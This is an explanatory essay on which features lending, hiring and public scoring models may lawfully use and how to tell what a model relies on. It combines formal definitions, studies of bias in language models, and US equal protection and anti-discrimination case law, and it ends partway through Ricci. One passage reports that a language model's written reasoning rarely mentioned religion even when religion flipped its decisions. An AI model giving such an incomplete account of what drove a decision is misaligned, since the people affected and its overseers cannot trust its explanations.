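# Which features a model may legitimately use, and how to verify what it uses

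## What does it mean for a model to use a feature?

Banks, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to score, rank or select people based on facts about them, and then act on the results. The law limits which facts may count. In the United States, a lender may turn someone down for carrying too much debt but not for their religion, and a government must give a very strong reason for sorting people by race. Computer scientists have developed methods for finding out what a model's output depends on. Lawyers and computer scientists both speak of a model "using" race, sex or a zip code, but they can mean several different things by it.

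### A loan model

Suppose a lender offers three-year personal loans and records each applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job, and zip code. Each of these is a *feature*, a piece of information about a person or case that a model receives or computes. The lender wants to know whether the applicant will repay. It cannot observe that yet, so it picks a measured outcome to predict, such as default within three years. That outcome is the *target*. The target may differ from what the lender wants. For example, a borrower who pays the loan off early never defaults but brings in less interest.

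To train the model, the lender takes old loans whose features and outcomes it knows. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new applicant a *score*, here an estimated probability of default. Sargeant and Magnusson (2025), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, write the features of applicant $i$ as a list $x_i$ and the target as $y$, with $y=1$ for a default. The score is then $\hat{\pi}_i = \hat{p}(y=1 \mid x_i)$, and the lender approves the loan when $\hat{\pi}_i \leq \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold it chooses. If $\tau$ is 10%, the lender approves an applicant who scores 7% and rejects one who scores 12%. The algorithm keeps any feature that helps it predict, whether or not its use is legitimate.

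*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines a real system of this kind, a fintech platform whose proprietary model estimates default risk from a set of risk variables. No human is involved in approval or pricing. One of the paper's two datasets holds 125,345 applications for three-year loans, made between 2021 and 2023. The law bars the lender from collecting information such as applicants' race, so anyone comparing racial groups has to infer race from their names.

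### Supplied, encoded, relied on, unequal

Four claims about race and a loan model are easy to confuse.

- The lender *supplies* race if the model receives it as an input.
- Other inputs *encode* race if someone could read it out of them, whether or not this affects the score. The numbers that the model computes on the way to its output can encode race too.
- The model *relies* on race if changing it, with everything else held fixed, would change the output.
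- Outcomes are *unequal* if approval rates differ between racial groups, for whatever reason.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) formally defines reliance, which it calls influence. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input in question and $u$ all the other inputs. Then $x$ is influential if and only if there are values $x_1$, $x_2$ and $u$ for which $f(x_1,u) \neq f(x_2,u)$. Because one such case is enough, the definition covers both a model that refuses every Black applicant and one in which race changes the decision for a single borderline applicant in a million. A finding of reliance therefore isn't very informative unless it includes how often the output changes and by how much.

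The same paper has a set of toy home-loan models that pull the four claims apart. The bank operates in four zip codes. Two of them, $w_1$ and $w_2$, are predominantly white, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are predominantly Black. The bank also knows how interested each customer is in a loan, which has nothing to do with race. (For the arithmetic, treat the four areas as equal in size and each as wholly white or wholly Black.)

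In the crudest version, the bank decides by race itself. In a second, it has no race column and makes offers only in $w_1$ and $w_2$, with much the same effect. In a third, it makes offers in $w_1$ and $b_1$, which might be the suburbs. Race can still be inferred from zip code here, but half of each group gets an offer. Datta and colleagues also describe a bank that hides its discrimination. It sorts people by the racial make-up of their zip code, then evens out the totals with offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. In the simplest such scheme, the bank makes offers to interested customers in the white areas and to those with little interest in the Black areas. If half of each group is interested, half of each group gets an offer, and comparing offer rates doesn't reveal the discrimination.

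The table sets these four versions beside two others that complete the series. Zip code encodes race in every row.

| What the bank decides by | Race supplied | Race relied on | Offer rates differ by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race itself | yes | yes | yes |
| $w_1$, $w_2$ against $b_1$, $b_2$ | no | through zip code | yes |
| $w_1$, $b_1$ against $w_2$, $b_2$ | no | no | no |
| Zip code and interest, with matching totals | no | through zip code | no |
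| $w_1$, $b_1$ against $w_2$, $b_2$, with an idle race column | yes | no | no |
| Income, where incomes differ by race | no | no | yes |

Race is not an input to the two models marked "through zip code", so changing race alone, while keeping the zip code fixed, would not change their output. Whether depending on such a zip code counts as depending on race is determined by when a permitted feature is a *proxy*, or stand-in, for a forbidden one, and there are competing definitions of that.

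A dataset can also include a characteristic that no other feature encodes. Suppose the bank adds a column for sex. Men and women live in all four zip codes in about equal numbers, so zip code carries no information about sex, and deleting the column removes sex from the data altogether. Deleting a race column removes very little information about race, because zip code still carries most of it.

The bottom row of the table causes the most argument in practice. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, states that as of 2023 US mortgage lenders still refused applicants of colour more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. A gap that remains after accounting for these factors is harder to attribute to income alone. But it does not show which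 features any one lender's model relies on, because the figure combines many lenders, and each may have data that the comparison left out.

### Models that read text

When a model's input is a table, an auditor can start from the column headings. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, which can follow written instructions) has no headings, and nobody, including the company that built it, has listed its features. If someone tells it to act as a loan officer and gives it an applicant's letter, anything in the letter might affect the answer, from the size of the debt to a spelling mistake.

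*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model read 30 of the applications and proposed attributes that might matter. For each attribute, the researchers produced two versions of an application, one emphasizing it and one playing it down, and compared the decisions. With Google's Gemma 3 27B, signs of good English raised the approval rate by 4.8 percentage points and a formal tone raised it by 4.4. A single sentence about religious affiliation affected the decisions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. It cited religion in its written reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. These effects are small, and the rewritten applications do not always isolate one attribute cleanly; the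 researchers' quality check rejected 42% of the candidate attributes. The search also cannot find an attribute that was not proposed.

Models can use features that the text never states. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 language models assessed anonymised résumés. The models could infer ethnicity from language cues alone, and hobbies and activities pointed to gender. Résumés with markers of Chinese or Caucasian men fared better than those with markers of Malay or Indian women. The study deliberately used conspicuous markers, so the size of the gap reflects how susceptible the models are and does not measure discrimination in actual hiring.

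An inferred trait may also be wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six language models could match three handwritten exam answers to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45. Claude Fable 5 made 94% of the matches correctly. DeepSeek V4 made only 23% correctly, where guessing would give 33%, yet reported an average confidence of 88%. In 90% of trials, it attributed the 17-year-old's rather formal answer to one of the adults. Lee picked three texts that run against stereotype, so these results can't be used to estimate error rates on ordinary writing. Still, a lending model could refuse someone because of an age it has wrongly inferred, and a comparison of approval rates by applicants' real ages might miss it.

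Language models also supply the clearest real case of a trait that a model encodes but, on average, does not act on. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model passes its input through 48 layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the model's *internal states*. The average difference between the two groups' internal states started near zero and grew until the second-to-last layer. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference, which suggests that the internal states tracked race and not just a difference in names.

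The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names, so on average it did not rely on race. The qualification "on average" matters because the two applicants got different answers in 22 of the 1,500 pairs. Twelve of those favoured the white name and ten the Black name, so they nearly cancelled out. We can't tell from these counts whether race or something else about the particular names changed those 22 decisions.

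### The legal terms, and whom the law binds

A *protected characteristic* is a trait on which the law restricts decisions. The list depends on the country and the kind of decision. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as quoted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. Britain's Equality Act includes disability, pregnancy and sexual orientation. Most features are on no such list. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of an algorithm that rejects an applicant for owning an Android phone instead of an iPhone. Many people would call that unfair, but in their analysis UK law allows it because neither income nor spending habits are protected.

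*Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender requires a better score from women than from men. The nearest British concept, direct discrimination, is broader. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that it requires no hostile motive.

*Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. A lender that refuses everyone in certain zip codes could face a disparate-impact claim even if it never considered race. The doctrine is now in dispute in US lending. The CFPB rule, in force since July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, and Rouzer reports that two organisations sued in October to challenge the rule.

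Of the four claims about the loan model, the one about reliance roughly corresponds to disparate treatment, while a disparate-impact case starts from unequal outcomes. Proof that a model encodes race is not enough on its own to establish either.

American law also treats government and private decision-makers differently. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deny anyone within their jurisdiction "the equal protection of the laws". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Constitutional Equal Protection Analysis* (2026), the Fifth Amendment places the same obligation on the federal government, and a government needs a strong justification for distinctions based on race but a weaker one for those based on most other features. The guarantee does not apply to private companies. The GPO's *Fourteenth Amendment* (2022), a chapter of the official annotated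 Constitution, says the amendment limits discrimination only by governmental bodies, although courts have had trouble with cases where a private party acts in close connection with the state.

Statutes govern private discrimination, and Congress has generally based them on its power to regulate commerce. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, the Fair Housing Act covers housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers loans. So if a state housing agency and a private bank bought the same loan model, with the same columns and threshold, the agency would have to defend it under the Constitution, while the bank would instead have to defend it under the credit statute.

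For any such model, we need to find out which features the law governing the decision permits and how anyone, including the lender, could know which features the model used.

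## What link between a feature and an aim does equal protection require?

A state housing agency that adopts the loan model must be ready to defend its features under the Equal Protection Clause. The clause can't require the agency to treat every applicant alike, because any lending rule sorts people. The U.S. Supreme Court reaffirmed in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) that equal protection "must coexist with the practical necessity that most legislation classifies". Courts therefore examine how well a government's classification serves its aim, and how strictly they do so depends on the feature.

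Lawyers call the match between line and aim *fit*. Suppose the agency wants to avoid defaults and refuses everyone with less than a year in their current job. Some of the people it refuses would have repaid, which makes the rule over-inclusive. Some of the people with long service will default anyway, which makes it under-inclusive. Let $C$ be the people whom the rule burdens and $D$ the people who really have the problem the government is worried about. Then

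$$\text{over-inclusion} = \frac{|C \setminus D|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{under-inclusion} = \frac{|D \setminus C|}{|D|}.$$

Statisticians call these the false discovery rate and the false negative rate. Courts rarely calculate either, and the Supreme Court has never set a figure that a rule must reach, but the fractions make the cases easier to compare.

There are three tests.

| Test | Typical features | The aim must be | The link must be | Who has to prove it |
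|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | age, income, disability, most others | legitimate | rational | the challenger must disprove it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | sex, birth outside marriage | important | substantial | the government |
| Strict scrutiny | race, national origin | compelling | narrowly tailored, meaning necessary | the government |

Strict scrutiny also applies to laws that burden a fundamental right, such as voting. The last two tests together make up *heightened scrutiny*.

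Age and disability are in the top row even though many statutes list them as protected characteristics. CALI's *Nonracial Classifications and Equal Protection*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, reproduces the Court's explanation for age from *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976). The justices reasoned that older people have not faced the history of deliberate unequal treatment that racial minorities have, and that everyone who lives long enough will become old. The Court therefore applied the weakest test to a rule that retired state police officers at 50. It upheld the rule because fitness tends to decline with age, though it accepted that testing each officer might be better.

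### Any conceivable reason

*Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) concerned an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription but exempted sellers of ready-made reading glasses. The Supreme Court conceded that the requirement might often be wasteful, but upheld it because the legislature might have had reasons for it, such as that more prescriptions would mean more eye examinations. The Court also allowed the exemption, because a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time. It is therefore very hard to win at this level of review by arguing that a law is under-inclusive.

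*FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) confirmed that the reason used to defend a law need not be the legislature's own. Federal law required satellite-television systems serving multiple apartment buildings to obtain a local franchise unless the buildings had a common owner. The Court suggested that systems under one owner would tend to be small, so regulating them might cost more than it was worth. It held that it made no difference whether this reason had motivated Congress, which means a judge or a government lawyer can supply the reason years later.

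*Heller v. Doe*, decided the same year, concerned a Kentucky law that required less proof to commit someone to an institution for intellectual disability than for mental illness. The Court upheld the difference because intellectual disability could conceivably be easier to diagnose, since it appears in childhood. The state did not have to produce evidence, and the challengers had to rule out every conceivable basis for the law, even those not in the record. The Court also said that a reason needs some basis in reality, though a slight one is enough.

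According to Justia's *Traditional Equal Protection*, a set of annotations to the Constitution, if it is debatable whether a classification in an economic regulation will serve its purpose, challengers have no right to offer evidence that the legislature got it wrong. In practice challengers do build large trial records, but a good record may not help them.

### Methadone and the subway

The Supreme Court considered one such record in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979). The Transit Authority employed about 47,000 people and refused to hire anyone who used narcotics. It counted methadone, which clinics prescribe to treat heroin addiction, as a narcotic. The medical director could grant written exceptions but had never granted one for methadone. About 40,000 New Yorkers were receiving methadone treatment. Two dismissed employees and two rejected applicants argued that the ban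 excluded many people who could do the work.

The trial judge agreed with them. A strong majority of patients who had spent at least a year in treatment were free of illicit drugs, and the Authority could identify the unqualified ones with its ordinary screening plus some information from the clinics. The judge left part of the policy in place. The Authority could still keep all methadone users out of dangerous jobs and turn away anyone with less than a year of treatment. The remaining dispute was over the exclusion of longer-term patients from jobs such as cleaning subway cars.

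The U.S. Supreme Court inferred from the evidence that 20% to 30% of these longer-term patients had drug or alcohol problems. The ban also excluded the other 70% to 80%, which made it over-inclusive, though some of them would have been poor hires for other reasons, as in any group. The ban's error rate is lower if we count all methadone patients, including recent ones. The director of the city's second-largest programme estimated that only 33% were employable, which would make the ban wrong about a third of the time.

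The Court upheld the rule. It was willing to assume that the rule was broader than necessary and "probably unwise", but treated both as matters of personnel policy. The majority relied mostly on the cost and arbitrariness of the alternatives. A cut-off at one year would also misjudge people, since some patients do well after six months and others relapse after two years. Individual assessment would require checking with dozens of clinics of varying reliability and then monitoring each person after hiring. The end of treatment gave a clear line, and some uncertainty remained about anyone still in treatment.

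The majority also placed the burden of proof on the workers. In a footnote, it faulted them for failing to show that the Authority could exclude the unsuitable 30% as cheaply without the rule.

The workers also pointed out that the Authority dealt individually with many employees who drank on the job. The majority replied that spending money on one class of problem employees creates no constitutional duty to spend it on all of them. It also considered it irrelevant that the rule made less sense for some "ill-defined subparts" of the excluded group than for the group as a whole. That reasoning could apply to many failures of predictive models, which often work well on average and badly for some identifiable minority of people.

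Justice Powell agreed with the majority about current patients but saw no rational basis for excluding people who had successfully finished treatment. The majority did not decide that point but conceded that excluding them would be harder to justify.

### When a rule fails the weakest test

Some rules do fail, as one did in *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973). Congress had denied food stamps to any household that included someone unrelated to the other members. The government's lawyers argued that such households were more likely to commit fraud, which is conceivable. But other provisions already dealt with fraud, and people trying to cheat could get round the rule by rearranging their household on paper, while the very poor, who shared homes because they had to, could not. The legislative record also indicated a wish to keep "hippies" out of the programme. The Court held that a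 bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate aim.

*City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985) involved a planned home for 13 people with intellectual disabilities. The Texas city required a special permit for the home and then refused it, citing the neighbours' attitudes, a nearby school, the number of residents and a flood plain. It required no such permit for nursing homes, hospitals or fraternity houses, which could be just as crowded and just as exposed to flooding. The Court declined to apply a stricter test to disability, but it still struck down the permit requirement because it found that only prejudice explained why the city treated the home differently from these other buildings.

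Either case is hard to reconcile with *Beach*. If any conceivable reason is enough, preventing fraud should have been enough in *Moreno*, and the two dissenters there thought it was. Lawyers sometimes call this stricter review "rational basis with bite", but nobody has a reliable account of when courts apply it. Evidence of hostility towards the group seems to make it much more likely. In *Skrmetti*, the U.S. Supreme Court contrasted the law it was upholding with the permit requirement in *Cleburne*, for which the record had revealed no rational basis. It drew the same contrast with *Romer v. Evans* (1996), a rare defeat for a state, where the law was so broad that only animus seemed to explain it.

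### Sex: a real correlation that failed

An Oklahoma statute let women buy weak beer (3.2% alcohol) at 18 and made men wait until 21. The state said the aim was traffic safety and produced arrest figures for drivers aged 18 to 20. Police had arrested 2% of the young men for drunk driving and 0.18% of the young women. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that traffic safety was important but struck the law down, calling the fit between sex and drunk driving "unduly tenuous".

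Sex had some predictive value here, since a young man was about 11 times as likely as a young woman to be arrested. If the age group contained equal numbers of each, men made up about 92% of those arrested, so the law's under-inclusion was only about 8%. Its over-inclusion was 98%, because it restricted every young man when police had arrested only 20 of every 1,000.

The Court also objected that arrests are an unreliable measure of drunk driving, because officers who expect young men to be reckless may arrest them and drive their female friends home. It added that the surveys did not look at 3.2% beer separately, and that the law stopped young men only from buying the beer, not from drinking it, so a woman of 18 could buy it for her boyfriend.

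The over-inclusion in *Craig* was worse than in *Beazer*, so we can't attribute the different outcomes to the test alone. But the test mattered. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in *Craig*, would have applied rational basis review, which the arrest figures easily satisfied.

Better statistics don't guarantee that a sex classification will survive either. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026) cited the legal scholar Mary Anne Case, who had reviewed the sex classifications that the U.S. Supreme Court struck down in the last quarter of the twentieth century. Case found that nearly all of them were "overwhelmingly, though not perfectly, accurate". The Court had objected to using sex as a proxy even where it usually gave the right answer.

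In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the Supreme Court added that a state's justification for a sex classification must be genuine, not invented in response to a lawsuit. The Virginia Military Institute, a state college known for its harsh training, admitted only men. Virginia argued that a single-sex college added variety to the state's higher education, but the Court found no sign in the history that Virginia had excluded women for that reason. The state also argued that most women would not want the training or be suited to it. That was probably true, but it could not justify turning away women who wanted the training and were suited to it.

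This reverses the rule in *Beach*, under which a court will accept a reason for using an ordinary feature even if nobody held that reason at the time. To justify using sex, the government has to give the reason it actually had. An agency that put sex into its loan model would need something like a dated memo explaining why, and couldn't rely on an analysis it commissioned after someone sued.

### How good the fit must be after B.P.J.

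*B.P.J.*, decided on 30 June 2026, is the Court's latest extended discussion of fit. West Virginia and Idaho limit girls' and women's school sports teams to people whose sex at birth was female. Two transgender athletes sued. They accepted that the states could exclude males in general, but argued that the states' reasons, safety and fair competition, did not apply to the small group of transgender girls and women who had taken puberty blockers or hormones and who, they said, therefore had no physical advantage.

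Six justices upheld both laws. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that courts applying intermediate scrutiny examine how the classification relates to the overall problem, and that a state need not exempt individuals or subgroups from a rule that is sufficiently related to the state's aim in general. However, the majority said the link may be too weak if the state's reasons do not apply to "an especially large subclass" of the people covered. The law in *Craig* would presumably still fail on that ground, since traffic safety gave no reason to restrict the 98% of young men with no arrest.

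The three dissenters thought this lowered the bar. They relied on *Caban v. Mohammed* (1979), which concerned a New York law that let unmarried mothers, but not unmarried fathers, veto an adoption. The Court ruled for a father whose relationship with his children was as close as their mother's. Four years later, in *Lehr v. Robertson*, it ruled against a father who had never formed one. The dissenters read the two cases to mean that a state may use sex where it serves the aim but must stop where it doesn't, at least for a group that is easy to identify. They would have sent the case back for findings on whether the athletes' claim about physical advantage was true, but the majority held that it would not matter if it were.

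It's unclear how much of this applies to a government's scoring model. The principle about general fit is broad, and an agency could cite it to answer the complaint that a sex-based rule misjudges some women. But the majority repeatedly emphasized "the distinctive sports context", where separate teams are normal, and contrasted it with ordinary employment and education, where equal protection often requires a government to ignore a person's sex. That contrast would count against a state that scored job applicants partly by sex.

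### Race

To use race, the government must show that it has a compelling aim and needs to use race to achieve it. In her *B.P.J.* dissent, Sotomayor explains that a state may not use race if it can reach the same end another way, even if using race would be cheaper or more effective. So an agency could not defend a race column by proving that it improves the model's predictions. In *Beazer*, by contrast, the cost of the alternatives was one of the Authority's best arguments.

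*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) applied the strict test to university admissions. Harvard is private, but the Court judged it by the same standard as the public University of North Carolina because Title VI, a federal statute, covers institutions that take federal money. The Court ruled against both universities, which had counted race in favour of some applicants.

Harvard's aims included training future leaders and preparing students for a diverse society. The Court called these goals commendable but too vague for a judge to measure, so there was no way to tell whether the use of race achieved them or when it should end. The racial categories also fit the goals poorly. They grouped South Asian and East Asian applicants together, and it was unclear where an applicant from the Middle East belonged. Because places are limited, giving some applicants an advantage also puts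 others at a disadvantage.

The Court still allows a university to credit "an applicant's discussion of how race affected his or her life", as Justice Thomas noted in his *Skrmetti* concurrence. The university must be rewarding something about the individual, such as courage in the face of discrimination, and may not use the essay to find out the applicant's race indirectly. A human reader can at least try to separate that quality from the applicant's race, but whether a model reading the essay does so is a factual question about its internal workings.

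### Deciding which test applies

All of this assumes that a court knows what the government is classifying by. The outcome in *Skrmetti* depended on how the court answered that question. Tennessee prohibited doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, but allowed the same drugs for other conditions, such as puberty that starts too early. The challengers called this a sex classification. The majority held that the law classifies by age and medical use, so it applied rational basis review and upheld the law.

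The majority's argument resembles the definition of reliance as a change in output when one input changes. The majority was answering the challengers' argument from *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case in which the Court had said that the way to find a cause is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The majority argued that sex makes no difference to whether a transgender boy can have testosterone for gender dysphoria. It reasoned that if his sex at birth were changed from female to male, he still couldn't have the drug, because he would have no diagnosis that permits it.

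The dissent answered with the example of a girl who wants a drug to suppress unwanted facial hair. A doctor may prescribe it to her, but could not if her sex were changed to male. The majority replied that changing her sex in this example also changes the diagnosis. Both sides used the same thought experiment but disagreed about what to hold fixed. An auditor who changes "female" to "male" in an application must likewise decide whether to hold fixed the applicant's name, job history and other details that tend to go with sex.

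The majority added that a law does not trigger the stricter test merely by mentioning sex. A rule about a condition that only one sex can have, such as pregnancy, doesn't trigger it either unless a challenger proves that the rule is a pretext for discrimination. A state also can't avoid stricter review by rewording a law. For example, a ban on marrying "any person of a different race" would still classify by race.

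### What courts have done with actual models

The clearest ruling on a statistical model comes from Florida. A 2011 statute required at least half of a teacher's evaluation to depend on how much students' test scores had grown. The state built a *value-added model*, which is meant to separate a teacher's effect on test scores from other influences. It accounted for each student's earlier scores, attendance, disability status and other variables, and produced a teacher component $t$ and a school component $s$. A teacher's score was $t + 0.5s$.

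The model needed two years of scores in English or mathematics, so it worked as designed only for teachers of those subjects in certain grades, but districts used it for all teachers. They rated some teachers on their students' results in subjects those teachers did not teach, and others on the results of students they had never taught. The plaintiffs included teachers of art, music and eleventh-grade mathematics. All of them got much lower marks from the model than from the rest of their evaluations, and the marks affected their eligibility for raises.

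The teachers lost at trial and on appeal. Ravitch (2014), an education historian and critic of test-based evaluation, quotes the trial judge, who would be "hard-pressed to find anyone" who thought the system fair to these teachers but still found it rational. The appeal court agreed in Judge Jill Pryor's opinion in *Kim Cook v. Gary Chartrand* (2015), usually cited as *Cook v. Bennett*. The teachers argued that their districts were using the model against its own purpose, which was to credit each teacher with their own students' progress. Pryor looked instead to the statute's purpose, which was to improve students' performance. Officials could have believed that a good music teacher improves results across the school and that the model captures some of that improvement. They could also have believed that tying pay to school-wide scores gives everyone an incentive to help. The teachers' lawyers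 had conceded at oral argument that such beliefs were reasonable. A government can thus use a model for a purpose that poorly matches what the model predicts without violating equal protection.

Pryor had to distinguish two older cases that the teachers had cited. In *Armstead v. Starkville* (1972), a Mississippi school district used scores on the Graduate Record Examination, a test for entry to postgraduate study, to decide which teachers to hire and keep. In *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981), Florida required students to pass a test to graduate, and may have tested them on material they had not been taught. Courts found both practices irrational to the extent that the test could not measure what it was meant to. In *Armstead*, nobody disputed that the exam was useless for predicting who would teach well. Pryor also noted that both tests disproportionately harmed Black people, whereas the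 Florida teachers had not claimed any racial disparity.

Tennessee teachers also lost their challenge in *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), which a federal court dismissed under rational basis review. The state's statute based part of each evaluation on student achievement, including a value-added estimate, and teachers of untested subjects again received scores derived from other people's teaching. In another ruling the following year, a federal judge found that the system had potential problems but was sound enough for awarding bonuses, as Sawchuk (2016) reported in *Teacher-Evaluation Lawsuit in Tennessee Nixed by Federal Judge*.

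The plaintiffs in these suits also raised *substantive due process*, a separate constitutional rule against arbitrary laws. Where no fundamental right is involved, courts apply practically the same test as for equal protection, so the two claims succeed or fail together. *Procedural due process* requires a fair procedure before the government takes away something a person is legally entitled to, such as a job under contract. The plaintiffs' only success in this group of cases was on a procedural due process claim.

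Houston's school district used value-added scores to dismiss teachers, and the private company that calculated the scores kept its software secret. The court in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) saw a tension between that secrecy and teachers' right not to lose their jobs by mistake. Teachers could not recompute their own scores, and because the model compared teachers with one another, an error in one score could affect others. The court ruled for the district on equal protection and substantive due process but let the procedural due process claim go to trial. The district later settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not check.

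*State v. Loomis* (2016), the case people cite most often about sex in an algorithm, was decided on due-process grounds. A Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The tool took sex into account, though the parties disagreed about how. Loomis argued that this violated due process, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that he had not brought an equal-protection claim. The court rejected his argument. It reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so leaving sex out would make the scores less accurate. It also said Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in choosing the sentence.

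| Case | Equal protection | Due process |
|---|---|---|
| *Cook* | teachers lost | teachers lost (substantive) |
| *Wagner* | teachers lost | teachers lost (substantive) |
| *Houston* | teachers lost | teachers lost (substantive); claim went to trial (procedural) |
| *Loomis* | not raised | defendant lost |

So *Loomis* doesn't establish that a state may use sex in a risk score whenever this improves accuracy. In an equal-protection case, the state would have to prove a substantial link between sex and its aim, and a genuine reason for using sex. A real difference between the sexes may not be enough, since Oklahoma lost even though its arrest figures showed one. The state would have a better argument than Oklahoma had, though no one knows whether it would succeed. Sex is one input among many in a risk score, and a score that ignored it would tend to overstate the risk that women pose.

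### What the lowest level asks of a model

Suppose the state housing agency leaves race and sex out of its loan model but keeps years in the current job, and an applicant with six months in the job sues. The agency needs a legitimate aim, such as avoiding losses, and a conceivable link between that aim and time in the job. Here the link is that people who change jobs often may well have less steady incomes. The agency doesn't have to measure the link, report the model's error rate or show that a different feature would work worse. It can cite *Beazer* if the applicant proves that most people who are new to their jobs repay, and *Cook* if the model's designers built it to predict something else.

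The agency need not even know which features the model relies on. Suppose it used a language model that gave higher scores to letters in a formal tone. No official chose tone as a criterion or had any reason for using it. Under *Beach*, it is enough that a lawyer can suggest afterwards that careful writers may be careful borrowers. The applicant would need to show either that tone could not be relevant to repayment, the kind of irrelevance everyone agreed on for the exam in *Armstead*, or that the agency was acting out of hostility towards some group.

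The same ignorance would hurt the agency if the feature received heightened scrutiny. If the model inferred applicants' sex from their letters and used it, and a court treated this as a sex classification, *Virginia* would require the agency to justify it with the reason it actually had. An agency that did not know its model was using sex would have no such reason.

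## What do anti-discrimination statutes require of private companies?

Private companies must follow anti-discrimination statutes rather than the Equal Protection Clause, and the statutes are stricter for some features. For example, under the clause a government needs only a rational reason to classify people by age, but the Age Discrimination in Employment Act generally prohibits an employer from rejecting someone for being 55.

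Title VII, the statute with the most case law, forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It binds both public and private employers, and two of its leading cases concern city departments.

### A true average is no defence

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power paid retired men and women the same monthly pension if they had the same salary and length of service. Women live longer on average, so a typical woman would collect more in total. The department therefore deducted 14.84% more from women's wages than from men's. In *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

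Nobody disputed the mortality tables. But many women die younger than the average man, and each of them had paid extra for years of pension she would never receive. The Court wrote that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disadvantaging someone it doesn't fit. Its test was whether the department would have treated each employee differently but for her sex, and it plainly would have. The department also argued that its policy was justified by cost, but the Court found no cost defence in Title VII.

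This is stricter than the test in *Craig*, where Oklahoma could try to justify its rule with statistics. An employer that openly uses sex can't defend itself with statistics, however strong. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination either. The main exception is a *bona fide occupational qualification*, which lets an employer use sex, religion or national origin, but never race, where reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business.

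The department also argued that equal deductions would be unfair because men would in effect subsidise women's pensions. The Court replied that even a completely neutral practice will affect some groups more than others, and that this isn't always discrimination. Courts applying disparate-impact law have to distinguish the unequal effects that an employer must justify from those it may ignore.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

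*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) began at a power station in North Carolina where Black employees worked only in the labour department. The company required a high-school diploma for its better-paid departments. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, it added two written aptitude tests for new employees in those departments. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the diploma rule were doing the same jobs well without a diploma.

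The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither the diploma nor the tests had a demonstrated relation to job performance. It said Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices", and that good intentions did not make a requirement lawful if it excluded Black workers for no business reason.

In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made disparate impact cases harder to win by keeping the burden of proof on the workers throughout. Congress reversed that part of the ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into Title VII for the first time. A case now has three steps.

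1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

At the first step, an applicant must show that a hiring practice caused the imbalance in the workforce, not just that the imbalance exists. In *Wards Cove*, a salmon cannery had mostly non-white workers on the canning line and mostly white workers in its other jobs, but that comparison did not show that any hiring practice was the cause. If a model combines 200 features, an applicant might not be able to say which of them is responsible. Under the 1991 Act, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if its parts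 "are not capable of separation for analysis". An applicant could therefore challenge the model's score without knowing how the model arrived at it.

The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity", which leaves the second step open to very different readings.

### The four-fifths rule

For the first step, federal agencies use a rule of thumb they adopted in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

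In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 43 white and 19 Black firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, had taken an exam for promotion to lieutenant. Twenty-five of the white candidates and six of the Black candidates passed.

$$\frac{6/19}{25/43} = \frac{31.6\%}{58.1\%} \approx 0.54$$

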